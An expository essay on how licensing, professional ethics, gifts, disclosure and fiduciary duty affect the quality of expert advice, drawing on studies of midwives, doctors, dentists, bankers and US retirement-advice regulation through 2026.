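The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from American midwives. In the early twentieth century, about 700 mothers died for every 100,000 births. Most women gave birth at home with either a doctor or a midwife, so researchers can link the outcome to one person's work more easily than in a modern hospital. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states that had not previously regulated midwives began to require them to have licences.

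Anderson and colleagues compared changes in maternal deaths in these states with changes elsewhere and found that licensing reduced the deaths by 7% to 8%. Midwives attended 40% of births before the First World War. If that share still held and all the benefit went to their clients, deaths among those clients fell by about 18%.

When states licensed midwives, deaths from childbed fever, an infection that clean hands help prevent, fell by about 8%. Hygiene was improving everywhere, but that probably doesn't explain the drop, because deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth did not fall measurably.

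Even a little training seems to have made a large difference. In some states, midwives could get a licence after basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer, and the licensing laws there still reduced deaths by about 5%. States that required an examination did no better. Deaths fell by about 13% in states that required graduation from a school of midwifery, but there were too few of these states to rule out chance. Licensing had a larger effect in towns, where officials enforced the laws more strictly.

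These results cannot show whether the ban on unlicensed midwives was necessary. The states taught midwives to wash their hands and to call a doctor when a birth went wrong, and they might have saved many of the same lives by offering the lessons to anyone who wanted them. Anderson and colleagues mention research in Zambia, where teaching traditional birth attendants about newborn care greatly reduced early deaths among babies. But the least competent midwives may be the least likely to attend a voluntary class.

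The politics of these laws fit Friedman's account better than the results do. Doctors blamed midwives for childbed fever and campaigned to license or abolish them, although studies at the time found higher death rates among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives. Doctors often carried the infection from other patients. Yet the laws do not seem to have reduced the number of professional midwives, and may have raised it slightly. (The census missed many of the untrained women who helped at births, so nobody knows what happened to the total.)

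### Stricter licences and higher prices

Introducing a basic licence may do much more good than tightening an existing one. Anderson and colleagues describe a study by Kleiner and Kudrle, which found that Air Force recruits from states that licensed dentists strictly had no better teeth than recruits from other states. There was some evidence that dental work cost more in the strict states.

Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, found a similar pattern in home repairs. They studied more than a million requests on an American website where customers describe a job and professionals send quotes. They scored each state's licensing rules for each occupation by fees, examinations, experience and other requirements. Rules like Oregon's for pest control, which require two examinations and $206 in fees, received an average score. Rules like Rhode Island's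 for plumbers, which also require five years of experience, scored one standard deviation higher.

An increase of that size reduced the number of quotes by about 2% and raised the prices customers paid by about 3%. It had no measurable effect on how often customers gave five stars or used the site again.

Customers also paid little attention to licences. The site displayed a badge once it had checked a professional's licence, usually about six days after he submitted it. The badge did not measurably change his chance of getting a job, but his first customer review raised it. In a separate survey of 5,219 people who had hired someone for home repairs, fewer than 1% mentioned licensing among their three main reasons for choosing that person. Some of them may have relied on licensing without thinking about it, because they assumed that the state had already kept out the incompetent.

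Customer ratings are a poor measure of quality in a credence good. The owner of the leaking car cooler would probably give five stars to a mechanic who replaced it needlessly, and a customer whose new wiring will start a fire in ten years may be just as pleased. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that their data could miss hidden faults and rare disasters. Their study is therefore stronger evidence that strict licences raise prices than that they fail to improve safety.

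Kleiner and Soltas (2022) compared occupations that some American states license and others don't. Licensing reduced the total benefit that workers and consumers got from an occupation by 12% on average. But if licensing raised a price by $10, consumers became willing to pay about $8 more. That may reflect better work or only greater trust, and a client who can't judge the work can't tell which. The results looked more favourable in occupations that more states license, but we can infer little from them about doctors, whom every state licenses.

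### What longer training buys

Nurse practitioners are nurses with graduate training who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. In the United States, doctors train for 11 to 15 years after high school, including their first degree, and nurse practitioners train for roughly half as long. Since December 2016, the Veterans Health Administration has let nurse practitioners in its hospitals work without a doctor's supervision.

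*The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) studied 1.1 million visits to these hospitals' emergency departments. The departments gave nurse practitioners the healthier patients, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Chan and Chen instead used day-to-day changes in the number of nurse practitioners on duty, which were unrelated to who fell ill. A patient who arrived when more nurse practitioners were working was more likely to see one.

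Patients who saw a nurse practitioner stayed 11% longer, and their emergency care cost 7% more. They were also 20% more likely to need a hospital stay within 30 days that better care might have prevented. Such hospital stays are rare, so the increase was roughly one for every 400 patients. Deaths showed no clear difference. The gaps in cost and length of stay were smaller for patients with simpler problems.

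Longer training is only part of the explanation, because medical schools are also more selective than graduate nursing programmes. At seven universities that Chan and Chen checked, the medical schools admitted 3% to 7% of applicants, while the nursing programmes admitted 25% to 63%.

Performance varied much more within each profession than between doctors and nurse practitioners. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would outperform a randomly chosen doctor up to 38% of the time. Within either profession, someone at the 25th percentile of performance cost about $900,000 a year more in medical spending than someone at the 75th, about three times the average gap between the professions. A licence is therefore a fairly weak guide for a patient judging a particular doctor. The American Medical Association, whose members compete with nurse practitioners, publicised the average gap in *Nurse practitioners’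 care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*.

### Competence and loyalty

Examinations test whether an expert is competent to find the right answer, but not whether he is loyal enough to his client to give it when a different answer pays better. A dishonest candidate can describe the honest course of action in an examination because he gives up no money by doing so.

Many of the experts in the undercover tests would have passed such an examination. Most of the South African doctors recognised that a virus had caused the cough but gave needless drugs, so more training in diagnosis would probably not have changed much. Training might have helped more with the 50 Swiss dentists who recommended needless fillings, since some seem to have misread the X-ray.

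Lawmakers have also tried to test character. Midwifery laws often required evidence of "good moral character", which a friend could presumably provide. Mississippi, which had no examination, considered whether a midwife was known for calling a doctor to difficult births. This was a better test, because calling a doctor could mean giving up control of the case and perhaps some of the fee. But it can't be used for new graduates, who have no record of past conduct.

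Even a perfect test of character would eventually be out of date. By 45, a doctor who was honest at 28 may have taken on large debts, bought a share in a scanner, started drinking or fallen behind on new treatments. Refresher courses can update his knowledge, but they test his loyalty no better than examinations do. New York City went further with its midwives in the early twentieth century, requiring them to keep their homes and equipment open to inspection at all times.

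### Who disciplines the licensed?

Once an expert has qualified, the main threat to him is losing his licence, which could be a powerful deterrent. Suppose a dentist would earn $100,000 a year less in any other job and has 20 years left to work. Losing his licence would cost him $2 million, so even a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it would outweigh the $1,000 he could make from a needless crown. The high incomes that Friedman objected to could therefore help keep dentists honest, but only if boards found and punished this kind of misconduct.

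Licensing boards depend heavily on complaints. A patient can complain about a dentist who is drunk or abusive, but she will not complain about an unnecessary crown if she believes she needed it. Another dentist might recognise the problem, but professionals are reluctant to report each other, according to Econlib's *Occupational Licensing*, an encyclopedia article on a website that favours free markets. The article adds that boards usually pursue unlicensed practitioners more eagerly than licensees, who are more likely to get into trouble for breaking rules that limit competition than for harming a client.

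State medical boards also differ in how often they discipline doctors. The campaign group Public Citizen has ranked them for many years, and the strictest boards take serious action several times as often, per doctor, as the most lenient. A high rate could mean a vigilant board or worse doctors, but doctors are unlikely to differ that much from state to state.

Because each state issues its own licences, American doctors who got into trouble in one state could often start again in another. In response, Congress passed a law in 1986 that created a national database of disciplinary actions and malpractice payments. Licensing boards and hospitals can search it, but the public cannot. It contains only what someone has reported, so a doctor whose first board did nothing may arrive in the next state with a clean record.

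Critics say that licensing boards made up of a profession's own members protect their colleagues. Defenders usually reply that only colleagues can judge the work. That is true of a misread dental X-ray, but lay people could judge assault, drunkenness or billing for visits that never took place. For the X-ray, a lay board would need a dentist to testify, and might find few willing. It could at least choose one from another state, who would be less likely to know the accused or compete with him.

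A profession has some reason to police itself, since its members share a reputation. Gehrig and Jost (1995), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, showed that suppliers may want to set and enforce their own standards, but that the incentive weakens as the group grows and as checking becomes more expensive. Their model also covers experience goods, whose buyers eventually discover poor quality. A large profession whose clients rarely discover bad work has much less reason to punish it.

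## Professional ethics, gifts and disclosure

Licensing boards rarely hear about unnecessary dental crowns, but a code of ethics is supposed to guide dentists even when nobody could prove they had broken it. Doctors have such a code in the Declaration of Geneva, a version of the Hippocratic Oath written in 1948 in response to Nazi medical crimes. It commits them to making the patient's health and life their "first consideration".

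Most medical graduates still swear some form of the oath, usually in public, so those who break it put their honour at risk. But the declaration also contains the promise "My colleagues will be my brothers", which does little to encourage a doctor to report a colleague. The declaration does not mention the cost of treatment.

Sociologists have disagreed about what such promises are for. In *The Professions and Social Structure* (1939), Talcott Parsons argued that doctors need not be less selfish than businessmen to behave differently. Doctors win their colleagues' respect by putting patients first, so even an ambitious doctor has a selfish reason to do so.

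Eliot Freidson was more sceptical in *Profession of Medicine* (1970). He thought a profession was distinguished by control over its own work, and that claiming to serve the public helps an occupation win that control but doesn't show that its members live up to the claim. Magali Sarfatti Larson went further in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), describing professions as projects for turning scarce knowledge into market power and status, with ethics as part of their case to the public. This is close to Friedman's view of licensing. But even a code that a profession adopted to protect its income could make some of its members behave better.

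### Reminding medical students of the oath

Researchers cannot randomly assign ethics to doctors, so economists study small decisions in experiments. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues (2011) asked medical students to choose treatments for imaginary patients, and converted the patients' benefits into donations for real ones. The students provided too much under fee-for-service and too little under capitation. Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2016) found that practising doctors and non-medical students also provided more under fee-for-service, so medical training evidently does not cancel the effect of pay.

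Kesternich, Schumacher and Winter (2014), in *Professional norms and physician behavior*, tested the effect of a medical oath. They asked 132 medical students in Munich to make choices online about sharing money. Beforehand, 37 of the students, chosen at random, read the Declaration of Geneva in a survey question about how important the oath should be for doctors today. In the first four choices, each student had 15 tokens, worth 50 cents each, and could give up as many as 10 to benefit another student or a charity. Students who had read the oath gave up 4.8 tokens on average, compared with 3.3 for those who hadn't, a difference of about 75 cents.

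The oath also made students less sensitive to how much their gifts benefited the recipient. It raised giving by 25% when each token benefited the recipient most, and by 81% when each token benefited the recipient least.

In eight further choices, three other participants bore the cost, much as taxpayers or insured people pay for someone else's treatment. Students who had seen the oath provided about 25% more, although every extra unit cost the payers more than anyone else gained. The student also earned money by providing more in six of these choices, and the oath had no statistically significant effect in the two where the student gained nothing. Kesternich and colleagues suspect the oath's effect was wearing off by then.

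Professional ethics may not prevent overtreatment. An oath that puts the patient first may restrain a doctor who is tempted to skimp, but it gives him no reason to refuse a treatment that helps the patient slightly, earns him a fee and costs an insurer a great deal. A survey in which students read an oath is limited evidence, because one question exposes them to far less professional ethics than years of medical school, and they may guess what the researchers hope to see.

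### Are bankers less honest when they think about work?

An occupation's norms might also make people behave worse. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results. Each winning toss was worth about $20, but participants got the money only if they reported winning at least as much as a randomly chosen person in an earlier trial. Before the tosses, some answered questions about their jobs and the others about topics such as watching television.

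The bankers who had been thinking about television reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, close to the 50% expected from honest people. Those who had been thinking about their jobs reported 58.2%. If nobody lied to their own disadvantage, the second group reported about one in six of its losing tosses as wins. Cohn and colleagues found no significant effect when they reminded 133 people in other industries of their jobs, or when they asked 222 students about banks. They blamed the culture of banking and suggested remedies including an oath for bankers.

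Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 768 bankers in the Middle East and Asia and found no significant effect. They approached 27 financial institutions, but only two commercial banks agreed to take part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019). Banks with something to hide may have refused, so the new result does not refute the old one. But the old result came from a single bank, so it is weak evidence about the whole industry.

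### Lunch with a drug company

A doctor who would refuse a bribe may still accept lunch from a sales representative. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for Medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) compared records of such meals with the prescriptions of 279,669 American doctors. The meals promoted four brand-name drugs and cost less than $20 on average.

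Doctors who received a single meal had 18% higher odds of choosing the promoted statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, over other statins. For the promoted antidepressant, the odds were 118% higher. That drug made up only 0.6% of prescriptions of its kind, so the increase would take a doctor from that average to about 1.3%. DeJong and colleagues stressed that they had found an association, which need not mean that the meals changed prescribing. Representatives might take lunch to doctors who already like the drug.

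Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2024) got around this problem in *No Free Lunch?* by using the policies of university hospitals that restrict what their doctors can accept from drug companies. These restrictions give sales representatives less reason to visit the area, so nearby doctors who work elsewhere also get fewer meals. That drop probably has little to do with those doctors' own opinions of the drugs. By comparing heart specialists more and less exposed to the policies, Grennan and colleagues estimated that accepting meals from a company raised a doctor's prescribing of its statin by 34% on average.

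The effect varied greatly among doctors. It was about twice the average at the 90th percentile and indistinguishable from zero at the 10th. The companies seemed to know this, since they chose doctors who were easily influenced. They also favoured doctors who would otherwise have prescribed less of the drug than average.

The meals may still have helped patients. The two promoted statins cost about seven times as much as generic ones, and much of the extra prescribing replaced generics. But doctors were prescribing statins to too few people, and some patients got one only because of the promotion. Grennan and colleagues estimated that patients gained overall, but would have lost if doctors had already been making the right choices.

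The results for cancer drugs look worse. In *Nothing for Something*, Carey, Daly and Li (2024) found that doctors prescribed 4% more of a company's drug in the year after the company paid them. The increase began in the month of the payment, which is hard to explain if the doctors already liked the drug. Paid doctors also began treating patients who were less likely to die, but the payments did not improve survival.

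Few doctors who accept free meals would say that the meals had influenced their judgement, and most may be sincere. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's dissertation on conflicts of interest, reviews research suggesting that such conflicts usually bias people without their intending it or noticing. Patients tend to think of deliberate corruption, and while many accept that gifts might influence doctors in general, few can imagine their own doctor being influenced. A code of ethics is of limited use because doctors cannot resist an influence they don't believe is affecting them.

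### Why an honest warning can backfire

If experts can't be relied on to notice their own bias, they could at least tell clients what might be causing it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure is cheap and lets experts keep the money that creates the conflict.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment on disclosure with 147 students and six jars of coins. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value for a client, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from a metre away and earned more for a more accurate estimate. Some advisers also earned more when the client was accurate, while others earned more when the client guessed too high. For half of the advisers paid for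 high guesses, the client saw a note in large print under the advice disclosing how the adviser was paid.

The table shows averages across the six jars, whose actual average value was $18.16. Advisers could earn a little extra for an accurate private estimate, so the first row should be close to what they believed.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
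|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated by $3.32 on average when the conflict was secret and by $7.10 when the client knew about it. Clients discounted the advice more after the warning, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. As a result, clients' estimates became less accurate and advisers earned more, even though disclosure was supposed to restrain them.

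Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. An adviser who expects the client to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. He may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has had fair warning, an effect they call moral licensing.

Clients find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain describes another experiment in which 112 students saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low before answering questions such as how many people lived in the United States. Some also read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly affected their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

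One flaw in the coin experiment is that almost everyone underestimated the jars' value, so exaggerated advice could accidentally bring clients closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average estimate was only two cents off, but individual clients did worse because their guesses were more scattered. Some had trusted the advice and others had largely ignored it. When the researchers measured errors against what unbiased advisers believed the jars were worth, disclosure still made clients less accurate.

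Other experiments are more favourable to disclosure. But Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in laboratories that make it unrealistically clear to the client that the adviser is lying on purpose. A patient whose doctor discloses a research grant from a drug company may instead conclude that the doctor is honest and knows the drug well.

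### When disclosure helps

In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), the psychologist Sunita Sah, with Loewenstein and Cain, found that clients trusted advice less after learning of a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow it. For example, a patient who refuses an operation after her surgeon has mentioned his fee may seem to be accusing him of greed. The pressure eased if someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, or if clients could decide in private or change their minds later. A leaflet before the appointment and a few days to think might therefore help patients more than disclosure by the surgeon in his office.

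Disclosure can also change what advisers do before they meet a client. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest often did so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. In a 2019 paper, Sah found that disclosure could reduce bias when it reminded advisers that their profession puts clients first. Disclosure therefore does not always create the moral licence that Cain and colleagues feared.

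Laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public have had mixed results. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises studies in which a Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, including generic ones. The fall in generics is a reason for caution because some patients may have gone without drugs they needed. The federal law hardly changed average payments, but companies paid larger sums to fewer doctors. Perhaps being named publicly embarrassed only the doctors who took an occasional lunch and not those who earned thousands.

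### What ethics needs in order to work

Some people treat others well without supervision, like the sellers in the 2011 laboratory experiment who gave every client the right treatment at their own expense. A profession that could admit only such people would need fewer other safeguards, but medical schools do not seem to do so. In an experiment that Kesternich and colleagues describe, Godager and Wiesen (2013) found that participants choosing treatments in the role of a doctor all gave some weight to patients' health, but differed substantially in how much.

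Training can make good conduct habitual only if it teaches good habits. Most of the South African doctors who prescribed needless antibiotics thought their colleagues would do the same, so professional custom gave them no reason to stop. Parsons's argument has a similar weakness, because the respect of colleagues restrains a doctor only if they see his work and disapprove of misconduct. A surgeon operates in front of other professionals, but a dentist with his own practice may work for years watched only by an assistant he employs.

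Even a well-trained and closely watched expert may give in to a large enough temptation, so it is safer to keep the temptation small. Unlike an oath or a disclosure, a ban on gifts also protects patients whose doctors sincerely believe that gifts don't affect them. Grennan and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Larkin and colleagues, which found that doctors at university hospitals with such restrictions prescribed significantly less of the promoted drugs.

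## Fiduciary duty and the US fight over investment advice

An oath relies on conscience and the respect of colleagues, but the law can make an expert pay damages for putting his own interests before his client's. Trustees and lawyers have long had a fiduciary duty to put their clients' interests first. Many people who give investment advice in the United States have no such duty, and since 2010 the federal government has tried to extend it to more of those who advise on retirement savings.

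### Loyalty, care and suitability

The two main parts of a fiduciary duty are loyalty, which means putting the client's interests before one's own, and care, which means working as skilfully and diligently as a prudent expert would. Under the weaker suitability standard, a recommendation must fit the client's circumstances and appetite for risk, but it need not be the best one available.

Suppose a 45-year-old has $100,000 to invest until she is 65. Two funds hold nearly the same shares. The first earns her 6% a year after costs. The second charges one percentage point more a year, partly to pay her adviser a commission, so it earns her 5%. After 20 years she would have about $320,700 in the first fund and $265,300 in the second. Choosing the second would cost her about $55,400, more than a sixth of what she could have had.

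Both funds suit a 45-year-old who is saving for retirement, so an adviser who only has to meet the suitability standard can recommend the second. A fiduciary who recommends it for the commission breaches his duty of loyalty. If he recommends it because he never looked for a cheaper one, he breaches his duty of care, even though he may be loyal.

She will probably not notice either breach. The second fund costs her only $1,000 more in the first year, and an ordinary rise or fall in share prices can change her savings by ten times that amount. But funds publish their costs, so a court can compare two similar funds fairly easily, while deciding whether a tooth had needed a crown would be much harder.

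### Who owes the duty

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 regulates firms that sell investment advice. The leading case on what they owe their clients is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc* (1963). An adviser had bought shares, recommended them to clients as long-term investments, and then sold his own at a profit when the price rose. The Court held that this "operates as a fraud or deceit", and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, could make the adviser disclose it. The order required him to disclose the trading, not to stop it. Disclosure is weak protection if clients handle a warning as badly as the clients in the experiment with the jars of coins.

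The 1940 Act does not cover brokers who give advice only as part of selling investments. For decades they mostly had to meet the suitability standard. Since 2020 the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has required them to act in a customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. Money Talks News' *5 Things You Need to Know*, a consumer guide that favours stricter rules, explains that the regulation still falls short of a full fiduciary duty. The regulation applies mainly when a broker makes a recommendation, while a fiduciary's duty often continues, and it does not cover all insurance products.

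A separate, stricter law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, governs retirement savings. It bars fiduciary advisers from accepting pay that varies with their advice, or payments from third parties, unless the Department of Labor grants an exemption. Advisers paid mainly by commission therefore have a strong reason to avoid being fiduciaries.

The Labor Department's 1975 regulation makes it fairly easy for an adviser to avoid fiduciary status, because he must meet all five of its conditions to count as a fiduciary. Mondaq's *What's Old Is New Again* (2026) lists the conditions. The adviser must recommend investments, do so regularly, and have a mutual understanding with the client. Under that understanding, his advice must serve as a primary basis for her decisions, and he must tailor it to her needs.

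The "regular basis" condition matters most when workers leave a job. They can often move their savings from their employer's retirement plan to an individual retirement account, a transfer called a rollover. This may be the largest financial decision of their lives, but they may need advice about it only once. According to National Law Review's *Back to the Future*, an adviser who gives only that one piece of advice will typically not be a fiduciary.

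Rollovers totaled about $855 billion in 2025, according to figures from LIMRA, an insurance industry research group, cited by Money Talks News. The average rollover for people aged 50 to 74 was over $220,000. At the returns in the earlier example, paying 1% more a year on that sum would cost a saver about $122,000 over 20 years.

Fees based on assets, like commissions, can bias advice. An adviser who charges 1% a year to manage a client's savings would earn about $2,200 a year if the client rolled over $220,000 from her employer's plan, and nothing if she left it there. Even an adviser who owes her a full fiduciary duty would be tempted to recommend the rollover.

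### Four attempts to widen the 1975 test

The Labor Department has tried four times since 2010 to make more advisers fiduciaries.

| Year | What the department did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Proposed a broader definition of a fiduciary | The department withdrew it |
| 2016 | Issued a broader definition | A federal appeals court struck it down in 2018 |
| 2020 | Reinterpreted "regular basis" to cover some first-time rollover advice | Federal courts rejected the interpretation in 2023 and 2025 |
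| 2024 | Issued another broader definition | Two federal courts suspended it in July 2024 and struck it down in March 2026 |

In 2020 the department argued that a first recommendation to roll over savings could begin a lasting relationship and therefore count as regular advice. Mondaq (2026) reports that courts in Florida and Texas found this inconsistent with the 1975 test. The argument appeared in the introduction to an exemption, and the exemption itself survived. It lets fiduciaries accept commissions if their advice is in the client's best interest, their pay is reasonable and their statements are not misleading. It does not cover advice that comes solely from software on a website.

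*DOL Rollover Requirements Under PTE 2020-02 Remain in Effect*, by the lawyer Antonakakis (2026), explains that firms relying on the exemption must still acknowledge in writing that they are fiduciaries and give the client specific reasons for a rollover. They must also review their compliance each year and have a senior executive certify the report. An adviser who is not a fiduciary under the 1975 test needs no exemption, so these requirements do not apply to him.

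The latest rule to be defeated was one the Department of Labor issued on 25 April 2024, according to its notice in the government's Federal Register, *Retirement Security Rule* (2026). Groups representing insurers and insurance agents soon challenged it in two federal district courts in Texas, which suspended it on 25 and 26 July, before it could take effect. According to Mondaq's *DOL Reinstates Historic “Five-Part” Fiduciary Test* (2026), a court found the rule probably conflicted with the 1974 law. The Supreme Court had recently told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the laws they administer.

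The Biden administration appealed, but the Trump administration abandoned the appeal in November 2025. The two district courts struck down the rule on 12 and 17 March 2026. The department formally restored the 1975 test in a notice of 20 March, though that test had applied throughout.

In a press release, the Department of Labor (2026) said it had no current plans for another rule. It argued that the 2024 version would have treated brokers and insurance agents as fiduciaries even when they had no "relationship of trust and confidence" with their customers, and that the SEC and the states already regulate these brokers and agents. The department has proposed a separate rule on how employers' plans select their investments, but it would not change which advisers count as fiduciaries.

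The department's argument is reasonable for a customer who knows she is talking to a salesman, but less convincing for one who mistakes him for an independent adviser. She may trust him completely at their first meeting, and they may never meet again if he persuades her to move her life's savings into an expensive annuity.

### What advisers told undercover savers

Undercover tests suggest that many advisers recommend what earns them commissions. In *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar 2012), trained researchers visited American advisers with imaginary portfolios. Some portfolios contained mistakes that are profitable for advisers, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others went against advisers' interests, including one of cheap index funds, which track the market.

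The advisers often reinforced their clients' mistakes when those mistakes made the advisers money. They recommended actively managed funds, which charge more because their managers pick shares, even to clients who already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. Like the Swiss dental patient, these clients could only lose by accepting the advice.

Schoar warned in a statement to Congress that honest advisers may struggle to compete for clients who know little about finance, because less scrupulous advisers can attract those clients with exaggerated claims. Good experts have a similar problem in Leland's model.

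The results were worse in India, where Anagol, Cole and Sarkar sent undercover customers to life insurance agents for *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2013). Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, while whole life insurance combines cover with savings. The researchers calculated that buying term insurance and putting the rest of the money in a savings account could be worth more than six times as much as a whole life policy.

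In 60 pilot visits, the customers described needs that term insurance would meet. Agents gave the right advice 9% of the time and otherwise recommended far more expensive products. In the later experiments, agents recommended clearly inferior products 60% to 90% of the time, depending on what the customer said.

Commissions are an obvious explanation. At one Indian bank, agents could earn up to 35% of the premium in the first year of a whole life policy and up to 25% for a term policy. Whole life premiums are also much higher for the same cover. If a whole life policy cost 25,000 rupees a year and a term policy 2,500, the agent could earn 8,750 rupees from the first and 625 from the second.

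But the agents also wanted to agree with the customer. Anagol and colleagues randomly varied which product the customer needed and which one he said he preferred. Agents responded as much to a customer's mistaken preference as to his real need, even when the suitable product paid them more. An agent who contradicts a customer may lose the sale, much as the South African doctors feared losing patients.

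Insurance agents gave better advice when the customer mentioned that he had already spoken to another agent. The Swiss dentists did not respond to a similar hint. Perhaps this is because a rival agent can expose bad advice by showing the customer a cheaper policy, while a patient whose dentists disagree about an X-ray still can't tell which one is right.

From July 2010, Indian law required insurance agents to disclose their commissions on a type of life insurance whose value depended on investments. Agents became much less likely to recommend it and switched to whole life policies, which paid higher commissions that they could still keep secret. American rules leave a similar gap if an adviser can avoid a strict duty on one product by selling another.

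Researchers can disagree about what counts as bad advice. A study funded by the European Commission, based on 1,200 undercover visits to financial advisers in 27 countries, rated the advice unsuitable almost 60% of the time. Anagol and colleagues point out that the study treated recommendations of shares or mutual funds as too risky, although economists normally advise people to hold some shares. The Indian results are easier to interpret because the recommended policies were worse than a combination the customer could have bought instead.

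### How much does bad advice cost?

In 2015 the White House estimated that conflicts of interest cost retirement savers $17 billion a year. It multiplied about $1.7 trillion of savings by an estimated loss of 1% a year. *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018), a brief from ideas42, a behavioural research organisation that worked on the American undercover test, repeats both figures.

The 1% is the debatable part. It came largely from research on mutual funds sold through brokers, but the $17 billion also covers other investments, such as annuities. Anagol and colleagues describe one of these studies, by Bergstresser and others, which found that broker-sold funds did worse than funds sold in other ways, even before subtracting their higher fees. Critics objected that comparing returns ignores other benefits of advice, such as persuading people to save at all, and that a broker's clients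 might have done even worse on their own.

Even if the 1% estimate is right, a fiduciary duty would not necessarily recover all of it. A better test is to compare advisers who owe the duty with advisers who do not. Courts hold brokers to a fiduciary duty in only some American states. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025) used this difference to study deferred annuities, insurance contracts that people pay into now for income later.

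In an earlier draft, Bhattacharya and colleagues reported that the duty raised buyers' risk-adjusted returns by a quarter of a percentage point a year. On $100,000 that would otherwise earn 5% a year, this adds about $13,000 over 20 years, roughly a quarter of the loss in the two-fund example. If the duty had the same effect on all $1.7 trillion, savers would gain about $4 billion a year rather than $17 billion. This estimate is rough because most of that money was not in deferred annuities.

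The duty could improve returns in two ways. Legal and administrative costs might drive some firms out of the market, leaving better ones. The threat of a lawsuit might also make bad advice less profitable for firms that stay. Bhattacharya and colleagues found evidence of both. This matters because a rule that worked only by driving firms out could eventually leave clients with too few advisers. In their simulations, advice kept improving as the duty became stricter, but the model's predictions might not hold for rules much stricter than any state has tried.

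The 2016 rule provides a second test. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, by Egan, Ge and Tang, covers variable annuities, whose value depends on how the buyer's money is invested. Brokers' commissions ranged from nothing to more than 10% of what the buyer paid in, and were higher for annuities with higher costs and more complaints. Sales were about four times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. According to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*, the researchers concluded that investors benefited from the rule on average, even after allowing for a fall in annuity sales.

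### Would small savers lose their advisers?

The industry argues that a stricter duty leaves people with modest savings without advice. Suppose it costs an adviser $1,000 a year to look after a client. If he charges 1% of a client's savings each year, he loses money on anyone with less than $100,000. A broker whose work ends with the sale can serve a client with $20,000 if a fund company pays him a 5% commission, which gives him $1,000 upfront.

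His advice may help her even if it is biased. Without it, she might leave the money in a savings account at 1% a year and have about $24,400 after 20 years. In the expensive fund from the earlier example, she would have about $53,100. A cheap fund would have given her $64,100, but she can't choose it if she never hears of it. Anagol and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not measure this benefit of sales agents. They quote a 1906 magazine article that said people had to be "clubbed into" buying life insurance.

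The industry's evidence is weaker than its argument. Finseca (2026), an association of financial professionals, welcomed the March judgments and cited a study by the consulting firm Deloitte. The study found that more than 10 million retirement accounts, holding about $900 billion, lost access to professional guidance after the 2016 rule. The average of about $90,000 per account does not show how many of the owners had modest savings, and some of them may have found advice elsewhere.

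Studies of actual sales do not show the predicted harm. Egan told InvestmentNews that he and his colleagues found no evidence that the 2016 rule pushed smaller investors out of the market, though an annuity industry trade association disagreed with that conclusion. Bhattacharya and colleagues found in their earlier draft that the state-level duty did not reduce the volume of annuities sold. Both studies cover people who buy annuities, so they provide little evidence about a saver with $20,000 who has never met an adviser.

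Harsher measures could still do the damage the industry fears. In a study of retirees choosing annuities, Boehm estimated that a ban that left them without advice would do about as much harm as good. They would escape biased recommendations, but they would make more mistakes and annuities would become more expensive. When mainly people who expect to live long buy annuities, insurers have to pay out for longer and must charge more. A fiduciary duty is milder because it lets advisers keep working and, with an exemption, accept commissions.

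### Advisers who take their own bad advice

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) compared the portfolios of Canadian advisers with those of their clients and found that the advisers typically invested their own money as they told their clients to. They traded too often, chased funds that had recently done well, bought expensive actively managed funds and diversified too little. Their own returns were about as poor as their clients'. These findings challenge the debate's assumption so far that advisers know better than the advice they give.

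Most of these advisers apparently believed their own advice. They kept investing in the same way after they left the industry, when buying an expensive fund for themselves could no longer help them convince clients.

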